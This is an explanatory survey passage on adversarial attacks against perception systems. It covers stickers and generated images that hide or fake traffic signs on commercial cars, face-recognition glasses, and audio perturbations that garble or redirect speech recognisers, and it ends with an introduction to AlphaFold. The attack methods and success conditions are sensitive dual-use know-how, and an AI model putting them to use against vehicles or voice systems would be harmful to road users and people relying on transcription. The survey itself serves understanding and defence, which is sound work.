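Results for impersonation varied much more. Of six pairs of wearer and target, two succeeded in every picture, two in about 88% and two in about 16%. When the researchers required the winning probability to exceed a threshold, which is an ordinary setting in a recogniser, the top two stayed at 100%, the middle two fell to 75% and 48%, and the weakest two fell to zero. All the pictures were taken in a room without outside windows, with the wearers at a fixed distance and keeping a neutral expression, so the conditions were closer to those at a door inside an office building than on a street.

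### Sign-hiding attacks on four car models

For years, researchers studying altered signs mostly tested networks that academics had trained or downloaded. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 security conference NDSS, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the published attacks on cars on sale. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They did not disclose which manufacturer each result belongs to.

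The researchers tested only *hiding attacks*, which are meant to stop the car from detecting a real sign. They chose the three published methods that had been shown to transfer between networks in the physical world. These were RP2, in the later version that Eykholt and colleagues made for detectors, SIB from 2019 and FTE from 2022. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. Their version of SIB was stronger than the published one, and the other two were about as strong as the originals. They prepared every attack on two public detectors because they had no access to the software in the cars.

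One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and Car 2 recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. Three methods and two surrogate models for each function made 30 combinations. The researchers drove each car past each altered sign three times, at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, and watched whether the sign appeared on the car's display when it should.

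| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Car 2, stop sign | The other four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 6 runs | 0 of 24 runs |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 6 runs | 0 of 24 runs |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 24 runs |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But the two combinations that worked did so in all three runs, and Car 2 never displayed the stop sign with those stickers on it. Anyone who knew which stickers to print could rely on them against that model, despite the low average across all the cars.

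The original transfer rates did not predict which attack would work. FTE had by far the highest rate, and its inventors had also reported success against one unnamed commercial vehicle, yet it failed in all 30 runs here. RP2 worked against a car despite having the lowest rate. Unaltered signs appeared correctly in every run. Stored maps cannot explain the failures either, because no map includes a temporary sign on a car park roof.

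Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales by five brands, one of which they did not test, and assumes that a single model represents everything its manufacturer sells. They also ran each combination only three times, although the three runs always agreed, which suggests that more runs under the same conditions would have added little.

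### What the cars remember

While looking for a reason, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars keep signs in memory after they disappear from view. They parked a car, held up a sign for one to three seconds, took it away and waited for up to a minute before driving past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there, every time. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars stored the sign until they had passed its position, which the researchers call *spatial memorization*.

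Because of the memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. One failure is enough for the car to store the sign and display it at the right time. In an *appearing attack*, the attacker wants the car to see a sign that does not exist, and the memory works in the attacker's favour, since one detection is enough. If there are $m$ moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chances are

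$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-p)^m.$$

With 20 moments and a 90% chance of success at each, hiding a sign at all 20 works with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Making a false sign appear at least once fails only if all 20 moments fail, which has probability $0.1^{20}$, so it is almost certain to work. A component-level test would show a 90% success rate for both attacks. Even a poor false sign that succeeds at only 10% of moments would appear at least once with a probability of 88%.

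Treating the moments as independent is a simplification, because the same light falls on the sign throughout the approach and frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical. If an attack always worked either at every moment or at none, hiding and appearing would both succeed 90% of the time. Real approaches probably fall between full independence and this perfect link. The two successful combinations on Car 2 suggest that the link can be strong, because the stickers worked at every moment of three separate approaches.

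The number of moments depends on speed. Wang and colleagues assume two to five at normal driving speeds, so if hiding has a 90% chance of working at each moment, its chance of working at all of them is 59% to 81%. Their own test was much slower. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres from their starting point, compared with under four seconds at 30 miles per hour. The cars on the roof therefore had more chances to detect the sign than they would on a road, and the 28 failures may make them look somewhat safer than they are.

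Success rates also vary with distance, so the researchers split the approach into stretches and combined the rates for each stretch in the same way. They printed the attacks, tested them outdoors on public detectors, and averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and a range of assumptions about how quickly a car memorises a sign. The table compares the average share of frames in which the sign stayed hidden with the estimated chance of hiding it for the whole approach.

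| Attack | Frames, attacker has the weights | Whole approach | Frames, by transfer | Whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 hides the sign in more frames when the attacker has the network's weights than when the pattern is transferred from another network, but it is less likely to hide the sign for the whole approach. With the weights, it hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would notice and remember it. By transfer, it was mediocre at every distance, which gives it a better chance of hiding the sign throughout. The calculation that produces such patterns minimises the average loss over many views, but success against a car that remembers signs depends largely on the stretch where the pattern works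 worst.

Memory does not explain the whole result on the cars. Car 1 showed no sign of memory, yet all six attacks on its stop sign function failed. The only function that the attacks defeated belongs to a car with memory. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor. Another likely reason is that the attacks transferred badly to the manufacturers' networks, and nobody outside the companies can easily separate the two effects.

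### False signs and vehicles that react to them

If the arithmetic is roughly right, false signs should fool real cars much more often than hidden ones. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that they do. Its method, DiffSign, uses a model that generates images from a written description. Older attacks adjust individual pixels, but DiffSign adjusts the random starting point and an internal text setting from which the model builds the picture. One part of the objective favors pictures in which a detector detects the chosen sign. Another keeps the picture close to a description that leaves out the giveaway features, for example by replacing the word "STOP" with a ghost.

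The researchers drove two commercial cars past the printed pictures ten times for each arrangement, moving each car away between runs to clear its memory. The false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing, appeared on the display in 97% of runs. A public detector tested on its own gave a similar result for the speed limit, detecting the false sign in 97.7% of frames on a sunny day. In the same outdoor tests, it detected the false stop sign less often, in 85.4% of frames in sun, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night.

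Ma and colleagues acknowledge that two cars and two kinds of sign are a small sample. The method is also newer than the ones Wang and colleagues tested, so the gap between 97% and 6.67% reflects a better attack as well as an easier goal. The pictures are also somewhat conspicuous. Of 121 people, 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real stop sign, and only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life.

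People and detectors relied on different parts of the sign. When Ma and colleagues removed the text from the description of a stop sign, only 19% of people still recognised a stop sign, but the detector still recognised one in 82% of pictures. The detector's rate fell to 62% when they removed the shape and 69% when they removed the colour. The chatbots in the previous section were hard to mislead when a picture contained readable words, and Ma and colleagues suggest training sign detectors to rely more on text for the same reason.

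A false sign on the dashboard does not by itself cause an accident. To test whether a car would act on one, Ma and colleagues used a closed-loop simulation, in which the network's output controls the car and the car's movement determines what the camera records next. The simulated car stopped for the DiffSign picture in all ten trials, but never for any of three older false signs, one of them from SIB. The detector detected the SIB picture only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision, but detected the DiffSign picture from as far as 30 metres.

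This result limits the rule that an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues use their formula to estimate a 64.2% chance that a false sign made with SIB will appear at some point during the approach when the attack relies on transfer. That may be a fair estimate for a display, but to affect braking the sign has to appear early enough.

Experiments on moving hardware are rarer. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used small wheeled robots that follow a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A network takes the image from a single camera and outputs the point to steer towards. The researchers ran ten trials per attack, each with five seconds of normal operation followed by eight under attack, and measured how far the steering value moved from its normal average.

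Only one of their attacks on the robot's vision worked through the camera. A projector threw false lane lines onto the floor, which moved the steering by 0.27. Projected gradient descent moved it by 0.42, but for that attack the researchers assumed that an intruder had already broken into the robot's software and could alter each picture before it reached the network. The attack also ran on the robot's own processor and cut the frame rate by 68.5%, and the delay may account for some of the bad steering. An intruder with that much access could simply overwrite the steering command, which moved the steering by 0.72 and took almost no computing time.

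The robot tests show that a wrong output can physically move a vehicle. They are much weaker evidence about full-sized cars, which travel many times faster and may have other sensors to compare with the camera.

### When success against the network carries over

An attack's success against one component is a good guide to its success against the whole system when a single timely error is enough to make the product act, as with false signs on a display. For hidden signs, a success rate averaged over distance can be badly misleading, and the stretch of the approach where the attack works least well matters more. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which networks missed over 70% of the objects they should have detected, yet the complete driving system behaved normally because it also tracked objects and planned ahead.

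A car can store the location of a stop sign, but to steer it must keep measuring its position in the lane and adjusting, so small errors can build up. Nguyen and colleagues also cite work by Takami Sato and others in which a patch on the road surface made a car with automated lane-keeping leave its lane before the driver could react.

All of this assumes that the attack works on the network inside the product. A success rate measured on a public detector does not establish that, and the reported transfer rates of RP2, SIB and FTE poorly predicted the results on real cars.

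The same reasoning applies to faces. A door that opens at the first matching picture gives an impersonator many chances. If each picture matched independently 16% of the time, as in the weakest of the glasses experiments, the probability of at least one match in 20 pictures would be 97%. With the threshold that Sharif and colleagues tried, the same glasses never matched, and further attempts would probably not have helped. Someone dodging a surveillance camera, like someone hiding a sign, has to succeed in every picture. The wearer who escaped recognition in 97% of pictures would have only a 57% chance of going unrecognised in 20 independent ones.

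Products may also check that a face belongs to a live person. According to Sharif and colleagues, such checks largely stop attackers who hold up a photograph or wear a printed mask, but they might not stop glasses worn on a live face. Sharif and colleagues also report impersonating people to a commercial recogniser without knowing its internals. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) describes frames that are more robust and less conspicuous. These experiments are seven to ten years old, and their success rates cannot be applied to the face recognition now used in phones, offices and airports. Estimating the rates for those systems would require testing the finished products, as Wang and colleagues did for cars, with their own thresholds and live-person checks switched on.

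## Speech recognition: accuracy and attacks through audio

A speech recogniser turns a recording of any length into a string of words, although nothing in the recording marks where one word stops and the next begins. An attacker can try to make it output any sentence, whereas an image classifier can only output a label from a fixed list. However, the altered sound may have to go unnoticed by listeners and still work when played through a loudspeaker in a room.

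### From sound to text

A microphone recording speech typically measures air pressure 16,000 times a second, so ten seconds of sound become a list of 160,000 numbers. Most recognisers first convert this list into a *spectrogram* by cutting the recording into short overlapping windows and computing how much energy each window has at each frequency. Whisper, a family of open models from OpenAI, uses a log-Mel spectrogram, which has narrow bands for low frequencies and wide ones for high frequencies, much like human hearing. It processes recordings in 30-second chunks (Wong and Shen, 2025, *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*). Two other widely used models, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, skip the spectrogram and apply convolutional filters to the raw waveform.

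An *encoder* then produces one vector for each short stretch of sound, or *frame*. Each vector also reflects the surrounding sound. A *decoder* turns the sequence of vectors into text. The main types of decoder differ in how much each piece of text depends on the pieces before it.

With *connectionist temporal classification* (CTC), the network gives every frame a probability for each character and for a "blank". A fixed rule merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. If a hyphen stands for the blank, "cc-aa-t" and "-c-a-tt" both become "cat", while "hel-lo" keeps both of its l's. The probability of a transcript $y$ is the sum over all frame sequences $\pi$ that the rule $B$ reduces to it:

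$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{\pi:\,B(\pi)=y}\;\prod_t p_t(\pi_t).$$

Suppose the network assigns "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4 in each of two frames. Three sequences produce the transcript "a", with a total probability of 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84, and the empty transcript has the remaining 0.16. Because the sum covers every possible timing, nobody has to mark when each sound occurs in the training recordings.

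A transformer decoder writes the transcript piece by piece and takes into account everything it has written so far:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_i P(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},x).$$

It stops when it produces a special end marker. Some recent systems use a large language model already trained on text for this step. *Transducers* combine features of both designs. They move through the frames in order, as CTC does, but each output also depends on earlier ones. One variant, the token-and-duration transducer, also predicts how many frames it can skip, which makes it very fast.

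The deep networks of 2011 and 2012 replaced only one component of a larger system, and their Switchboard results are now out of date. In most current systems, a single network does the whole conversion from sound to text.

### Word error rate and the 2026 leaderboard

The standard score is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the substituted, deleted and inserted words and $N$ is the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says "please move my appointment to Tuesday morning at ten" and the transcript is "please remove my old appointment to Tuesday at ten". The recogniser has substituted "remove" for "move", inserted "old" and deleted "morning". Three errors in nine words give a rate of 33%. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, and a transcript with many inserted words can score more.

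*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on 12 datasets under the same conditions. Before counting errors, it removes punctuation, capitals and filler words and standardises spellings and numbers, so that "zero" and "0" match. The table shows the average word error rates of some of these systems as of 27 March 2026.

| System | Weights public | English, up to 30 seconds | Five other European languages | Long English recordings |
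|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | yes | 5.42% | 3.83% | 9.73% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | no | 5.83% | 2.67% | 7.32% |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | no | 6.21% | 3.23% | 8.34% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | yes | 6.32% | 4.81% | 10.7% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | yes | 7.44% | 4.81% | 11.2% |

Cohere's model made the fewest errors on short English recordings, about one in every 18 words. ElevenLabs led on long recordings and on the other languages. Error rates were lower for German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, but the test recordings in those languages consist of people reading aloud, while the English ones include meetings and company earnings calls. The lower rates therefore do not mean that these languages are easier.

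The type of decoder matters more for speed than for accuracy. On the same graphics processor, Cohere's model, which has a transformer decoder, transcribes an hour of short clips in about seven seconds. Parakeet, a token-and-duration transducer, takes about one second. One CTC model is nearly twice as fast as Parakeet, but its word error rate is 8.96%, and the most accurate CTC model ranks 34th.

Secondary sources report that the top score has since improved slightly. According to the online magazine gmagazine, IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B reached 5.33% about five weeks after Cohere's release, and two newer models have gone lower. LLM Reference's *Open ASR*, a benchmark tracking page, dates the IBM result to 30 April. Progress on clean recordings is now slow. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes Alibaba's new model as similar in accuracy to its predecessor, and on one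 English test set the error rate rose from 4.17% to 4.72%.

### Learning the test

The leading systems are a few tenths of a point apart, so small distortions in the test can decide their ranking. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a recogniser reproduces the official transcript even though the audio does not support it. They tested 11 open models, mainly on VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings that is part of the leaderboard.

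One test used mistakes in the official transcripts. A speaker may say "Thank you, Mr President" where the transcript has only "Mr President". The researchers compared the transcripts with the output of four independent models and kept the differences on which all four agreed. In a subset checked by human annotators, the annotators had also marked 93% of these differences. The mistakes affected about 40% of the clips and 3% of the words. In another test, the researchers silenced a spoken number, such as the "50" in "we also had 50 international US experts", and checked whether the model wrote the number anyway. A third test used spellings that sound identical. VoxPopuli always has "Mr" and LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, always has "Mister", so a model that switches between them accordingly must have detected which dataset a clip comes from.

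The highest-scoring open models reproduced official wording in all three situations. They also did so when a speech synthesiser imitated the voices of speakers from the test set, but often less with unfamiliar voices. When the researchers cut a clip down to the few words in question, models could often transcribe them correctly. The models could therefore still recognise those words, and the surrounding sound had triggered behaviour that suits the benchmark. In some cases, appending benchmark audio to another recording triggered the same behaviour.

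If 3% of the VoxPopuli transcript is wrong, a model that reproduced every mistake would score about three points better on that test set than a perfect transcriber. That would improve its average over the leaderboard's eight short English test sets by almost 0.4 points, slightly more than the gap between first and sixth place. No model is likely to gain the full amount, but the order of the top six is weak evidence about which model transcribes new speech best.

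Lebryk and colleagues work at Hume AI, a voice technology company with an interest in the matter. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) describes the company's competing leaderboard, which covers 40 systems and uses transcripts checked by people. Lebryk and colleagues' method is public, however, and Srivastav and colleagues themselves acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out that models were trained on test recordings.

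### What an average word error rate hides

A speech recognition model's average error rate on mostly clean recordings is a poor guide to its accuracy for speakers and conditions that the test sets leave out. The Wav2Vec2 model used in *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) had a word error rate of 2% on LibriSpeech and 26% on Common Voice, where volunteers with many accents record themselves on their own equipment. The model had been trained on LibriSpeech, so the gap has several causes, but a buyer who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy on recordings like those in Common Voice.

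Accuracy also differs widely between languages and dialects. ElevenLabs Scribe v2, which had an error rate of 2.67% on the five European languages, averaged 24.54% on six Arabic test sets that cover various dialects. *Sada-ASR* (2026) reports that figure in a comparison where its own system scored 17.17%. In an older comparison, the best of three commercial services had an error rate of 40.05%. *Sada-ASR* takes the other systems' scores from several publications, so the ranking is less certain than the size of the errors.

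*Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) points out that the leaderboard also lacks a controlled test of background noise or telephone compression. The paper introduces a Turkish benchmark that repeats the same 100 sentences under 20 combinations of noise and compression, so any rise in errors must come from the sound quality.

Word error rate also treats all words as equally important. In the appointment example, a transcript that only got "move" wrong, as "remove", would score 11%, and so would one that only left out "please". Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, give the example of "depart at fifteen" turning into "depart at fifty", a one-word error that makes someone miss a train. They cite research on medical conversations in which standard scores correlated poorly with the risks clinicians assigned to the errors.

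Several alternative measures are designed to capture meaning. Some compare vectors that represent whole sentences, but those vectors can be nearly the same for "fifteen" and "fifty". Others check whether a language model can answer questions correctly from the transcript, which is slow and can give different results on repeated runs. Lu and colleagues propose grading each error by whether it changes only the wording, how a listener would understand the speaker, or the eventual outcome. A small network learns these grades and then scores transcripts without a language model. None of these measures has replaced word error rate, and most of the attack studies below use it. An attack that raises the rate by 20 points may therefore have made a meeting's minutes unusable or only harder to read.

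### Making a recogniser hear a chosen sentence

In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published an attack that makes a recogniser transcribe a recording as a sentence of the attacker's choice. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, write this kind of attack as

$$\min_\delta\; J\big(f(x+\delta),t\big)+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dB}(\delta)-\mathrm{dB}(x)\le\tau.$$

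Here $x$ is the recording, $\delta$ the added sound, $t$ the chosen sentence and $J$ the recogniser's training loss, which is low when $t$ is a probable transcript. The loudness $\mathrm{dB}(x)$ is 20 times the logarithm of the largest sample. If the added sound peaks at one thirtieth of the speech's peak, its loudness minus that of the speech is about −30 decibels. As with images, backpropagation computes the slope for every input value, here 16,000 per second of sound.

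CTC makes the attacker's task easier because its loss sums over all possible timings, so the attacker does not have to decide when each letter of the false sentence should occur. The number of frames limits the sentence's length, but 50 frames a second, a common rate, allows far more text than anyone could speak in that time.

A limit on the peak is a crude guide to what people notice. The ear is far less sensitive to a quiet tone when a louder tone at a similar frequency sounds at the same time, an effect called *masking*. Later attacks use this to hide the change beneath the speech. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, computes from the original recording a threshold $M$ for every frequency and moment, below which a listener should hear nothing. The attack then minimises

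$$J_{\text{CTC}}(x+\delta)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\max\big(0,\,F(\delta)-M\big)\big\rVert_2,$$

where $F(\delta)$ is the spectrogram of the added sound. If the threshold at some frequency and moment is 0.3 and the added sound has a strength of 0.5, the excess of 0.2 counts against it. At a strength of 0.1, nothing counts, so the attack can use all the room that the speech provides.

### Through a loudspeaker

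An audio attack is easier when the sound file reaches the recogniser unchanged. When a loudspeaker plays the file, the equipment weakens some frequencies, the walls add echoes, and the recogniser starts its first frame at an unpredictable point. To account for this, Protopopov computed one change to the sound that works across many simulated conditions, as other researchers had done for stickers on road signs. Each step of the calculation passed the sound through more than 700 simulated rooms, a filter that imitates common loudspeakers and microphones, and random time shifts.

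Protopopov attacked Wav2Vec2 with access to its weights. For each version of the attack, he played one recording ten times through a small portable loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop. He counted a success only when the transcript exactly matched the attacker's chosen sentence. The word error rate is also measured against that sentence, so a low rate is good for the attacker.

| Conditions included in the calculation | Exact successes in 10 | Word error rate | Computing time |
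|---|---|---|---|
| All three, without masking | 0 | 44% | 1 hour |
| All three, with masking | 4 | 9% | 11.5 hours |
| Masking, but no equipment filter | 2 | 20% | 8.2 hours |
| Masking, but no time shifts | 1 | 24% | 5 hours |
| Masking, but no rooms | 0 | 87% | 1.1 hours |

The simulated rooms made by far the largest difference. Four successes in ten playbacks are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and all ten used the same recording. Protopopov had expected masking to weaken the attack, but it helped. This may be partly because the calculation with masking ran more than ten times as long as the one without.

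The hidden sound was still audible as noise. Protopopov had planned to raise $\lambda$ to 1, which would have put much more weight on keeping the sound below the hearing threshold, but he stopped at 0.15 because the number of steps grew so quickly. In this experiment, an attacker with a single graphics processor could not produce an exact, reliable and inaudible command through the air, even with access to the model's weights.

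### Interfering with live speech

An attack computed for one recording cannot be used on someone who is still talking, so some attacks instead use a sound that works on any speech. In 2024 Vyas Raina and colleagues computed a 0.64-second snippet that makes Whisper produce its end marker immediately, leaving the transcript empty. Wong and Shen repeated this on two small English versions of Whisper and found that the snippet still worked when it was about a quarter as loud, or somewhat shorter. Snippets placed at the beginning of 250 test recordings produced empty transcripts 93% to 94% of the time, but a snippet made for one of the two models never did so on the other.

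Xie and colleagues tried to compute a fitting change while a person speaks. Their program listens for one to four seconds and transcribes what it has heard. A language model guesses the next words, and a small network uses the sound and the text to generate three seconds of noise to play over the speech that follows. They measure loudness by the signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2},$$

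and require at least 20 decibels, which makes the noise at most a tenth as strong as the speech in amplitude. White noise at this level had almost no effect on Wav2Vec2, but the computed noise raised its word error rate from 2% to as much as 35.6%.

That highest figure assumes that the noise starts the moment the program stops listening, but the program needs 0.6 seconds on average to produce the noise. With delays of half a second or a second, the rate was between 11% and 21%, averaging 18.1%. A version that ignored the text averaged 15.6% under the same delays, so the language model helps much less than the highest figure suggests.

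It is also unclear why the language model helps. Replacing its guesses with a transcript of the words that actually followed usually weakened the attack. In the experiments without delay, an ordinary gradient attack with access to the entire recording also did worse than the live attack. Since an attacker with the whole recording can do anything a live attacker can, the gradient attack must have been far from the best possible. All these tests added the noise digitally, not through a loudspeaker.

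### Whether attacks cross from CTC to Whisper

Two papers from June 2026 appear to disagree about whether attacks prepared on one speech model transfer to models of a different design. Xie and colleagues prepared noise on Wav2Vec2 and tested it on other models. It raised the word error rate of HuBERT, which also uses CTC, from 2% on clean speech to as much as 19%. Whisper-small, which has a different design, stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its clean rate of 4%. They conclude that such attacks do not transfer between the two designs. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared altered speech on Whisper-small and measured error rates of 39.8% on HuBERT and 42.1% on Wav2Vec2.

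The direction of transfer alone could explain the difference, since transfer between image networks also depends on direction. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder can use context to correct a damaged stretch of sound better than a CTC decoder can. Whisper also takes a spectrogram as input instead of the raw waveform, and was trained on about 680,000 hours of labelled speech.

The methods differ even more than the directions. Xie and colleagues add noise to three seconds of a recording without having heard those seconds. Liao and colleagues have the complete recording and change how the speech itself sounds. A network called WavLM turns the speech into vectors $E(x)$, the attack shifts the vectors by $\delta$, and a speech synthesiser $V$ turns the result back into sound:

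$$x_{\text{adv}}=V\big(E(x)+\delta\big), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert\le 0.1\,\lVert E(x)\rVert.$$

The limit applies to the vectors, so the waveform may change much more than any limit on added noise would allow. The attack takes 50 steps and about ten seconds of computing per recording. Without the part of the objective that attacks the recogniser, Whisper-small's error rate was only 6.6%, so the errors do not come from passing the speech through the synthesiser.

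Liao and colleagues also ran several older attacks that add noise to the waveform, and most of these transferred poorly from Whisper-small to the CTC models, so the two papers largely agree about added noise. The attack that transferred well changed features of speech that different recognisers share. WavLM may also have helped the attack, because it learned from unlabelled speech in much the same way as HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. A good test would be to prepare the same attack on a CTC model and try it on Whisper, but neither paper does this.

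Ten volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of original and altered clips to be indistinguishable, and their transcripts of the altered clips had an error rate of 5.5%. In a small test with 100 sentences from three speakers, a loudspeaker played the altered speech and smartphones recorded it. The recogniser's error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered speech under the same conditions. This result is not directly comparable with Protopopov's four successes in ten, because Protopopov needed the recogniser to produce one particular sentence, while Liao and colleagues needed only a wrong transcript.

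### Copies of public models and commercial services

Many organisations take a public model such as Whisper, train it further on their own recordings, and keep the new weights secret. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this secrecy protects against attacks. They trained copies of four public models on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, computed adversarial noise on the public originals, and tested it on the copies without querying them beforehand. The noise was at least 27 decibels below the speech, or at most about one twenty-second of its amplitude.

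The attack raised the average word error rate of the copies from 16.4% to 92.6%. The least affected, a Polish version of Whisper Large v3 Turbo, went from 9.6% to 68.4%, and the most affected, an Arabic version of Whisper Medium, went from 24.7% to 110%. The attack still worked on copies that had trained on up to 1,000 hours of additional speech. Such training starts from the public weights and usually changes them only a little, so changes to the audio that mislead the original also mislead the copy. The name of the public model behind a private recogniser may therefore be the most useful thing for an attacker to know. A training method that Nafez and colleagues developed against this attack reduced the average error rate to 27.8%.

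Commercial services do not usually publish that name, so early attacks on them relied on queries instead. Jin and colleagues describe Devil's Whisper, in which Yuxuan Chen and colleagues sent many recordings to a service, trained a surrogate model on the responses and used it to attack Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft Cortana and Amazon Echo.

Jin and colleagues prepared 200 altered recordings on DeepSpeech2, an older public model, without querying the systems they were targeting. They then sent the recordings to the speech services of the Chinese companies Alibaba and iFlytek and to Whisper Large v3. They extended existing attacks by making the altered recording resemble a real recording of the chosen sentence in the lower layers of a speech network. They found that attacks using these layers, which represent basic properties of the sound, transferred better to other systems than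 attacks using higher layers.

| Attack | Alibaba | iFlytek | Whisper Large v3 | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 12.5% | 26.0% | 29.5% | 8.8 dB |
| The same, with the addition | 38.5% | 62.0% | 60.0% | 8.8 dB |
| FAAG, a faster variant | 5.0% | 20.5% | 10.5% | 15.0 dB |
| The same, with the addition | 27.5% | 41.0% | 42.0% | 13.1 dB |

An attempt counted as a success if more than half the characters in the transcript were wrong. Anyone listening would notice the attack, because at a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.8 decibels the noise has over a third of the amplitude of the speech, and these recordings scored 1.7 out of 5 on an automatic measure of quality. Such heavy noise might cause some errors by itself, but the two versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack are equally noisy, so the large difference between them must come from the addition.

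Although the attack was calculated to produce a chosen sentence, these rates do not show that an attacker could make either service write one. Xie and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hadi Abdullah and colleagues, which found that such targeted attacks are unlikely to transfer between real speech recognisers. Garbled output is enough to spoil a transcript or hide a conversation from automatic monitoring. But a voice assistant will usually do nothing in response to garbled words, so an attacker who wants it to carry out a command must make it recognise the exact words. Playing the command openly in a cloned voice may be easier.

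## Bioinformatics: accuracy and altered biological sequences

An attacker can change a pixel or a sound sample so slightly that the picture or the sentence stays the same. An attacker cannot change DNA so slightly, because each position holds one of four letters. The smallest possible change replaces one letter with another, and a single replacement can cause a disease. If a network's answer changes after such an edit, the network may be wrong, or the correct answer may have changed.

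### DNA, proteins and what networks predict

DNA is a long molecule made of four kinds of unit, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A *gene* is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into a similar molecule, RNA. For many genes, the cell then reads the RNA three letters at a time and builds a *protein*, a chain of amino acids. Each group of three letters, called a *codon*, specifies one of the 20 standard amino acids or marks the end of the chain.

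The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. A small pocket in the folded protein surrounds an iron-containing molecule and lets the iron pick up and release oxygen. Finding a protein's shape by experiment is expensive and often involves growing crystals of the protein and measuring how they scatter X-rays.

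Researchers use deep networks to predict this shape from the sequence. They also use them to predict whether a mutation is harmful and how the DNA around a gene controls when and where a cell uses it (*gene regulation*). Spencer and colleagues' 2014 networks predicted only the local form of each stretch of the chain, but current networks predict the position of every atom.

### How AlphaFold turns a sequence into a shape

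The best-known protein structure predictor is AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind announced in 2020. It first searches databases for similar proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences so that matching positions fall in the same column. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* explains that AlphaFold compares the sequences in this *multiple sequence alignment* to work out how the proteins are related by evolution.

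The alignment also contains clues about the shape. Suppose position 30 usually has a positive charge and position 75 a negative one, but in species where position 30 has become negative, position 75 has become positive. The two positions probably touch, because evolution has preserved the attraction between them.

The network stores what it computes in two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, so a protein of 200 amino acids gives 40,000 entries. In 48 successive blocks of layers, the network updates each table using the other. It also updates each pair using third positions, roughly as

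$$z_{ij}\leftarrow z_{ij}+g\Big(\sum_k a_{ik}\odot b_{jk}\Big),$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the vector for positions $i$ and $j$, the vectors $a_{ik}$ and $b_{jk}$ come from the entries for the pairs $(i,k)$ and $(j,k)$, the symbol $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry, and $g$ is a small learned function. The purpose is geometric. If two amino acids are both close to a third, they cannot be far from each other, and this kind of update helps the network to produce distances that fit together.

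A final module treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them in eight rounds. AlphaFold 2 then feeds the result back into the start of the network and repeats the calculation, three times by default. It also gives every amino acid a confidence score between 0 and 100.

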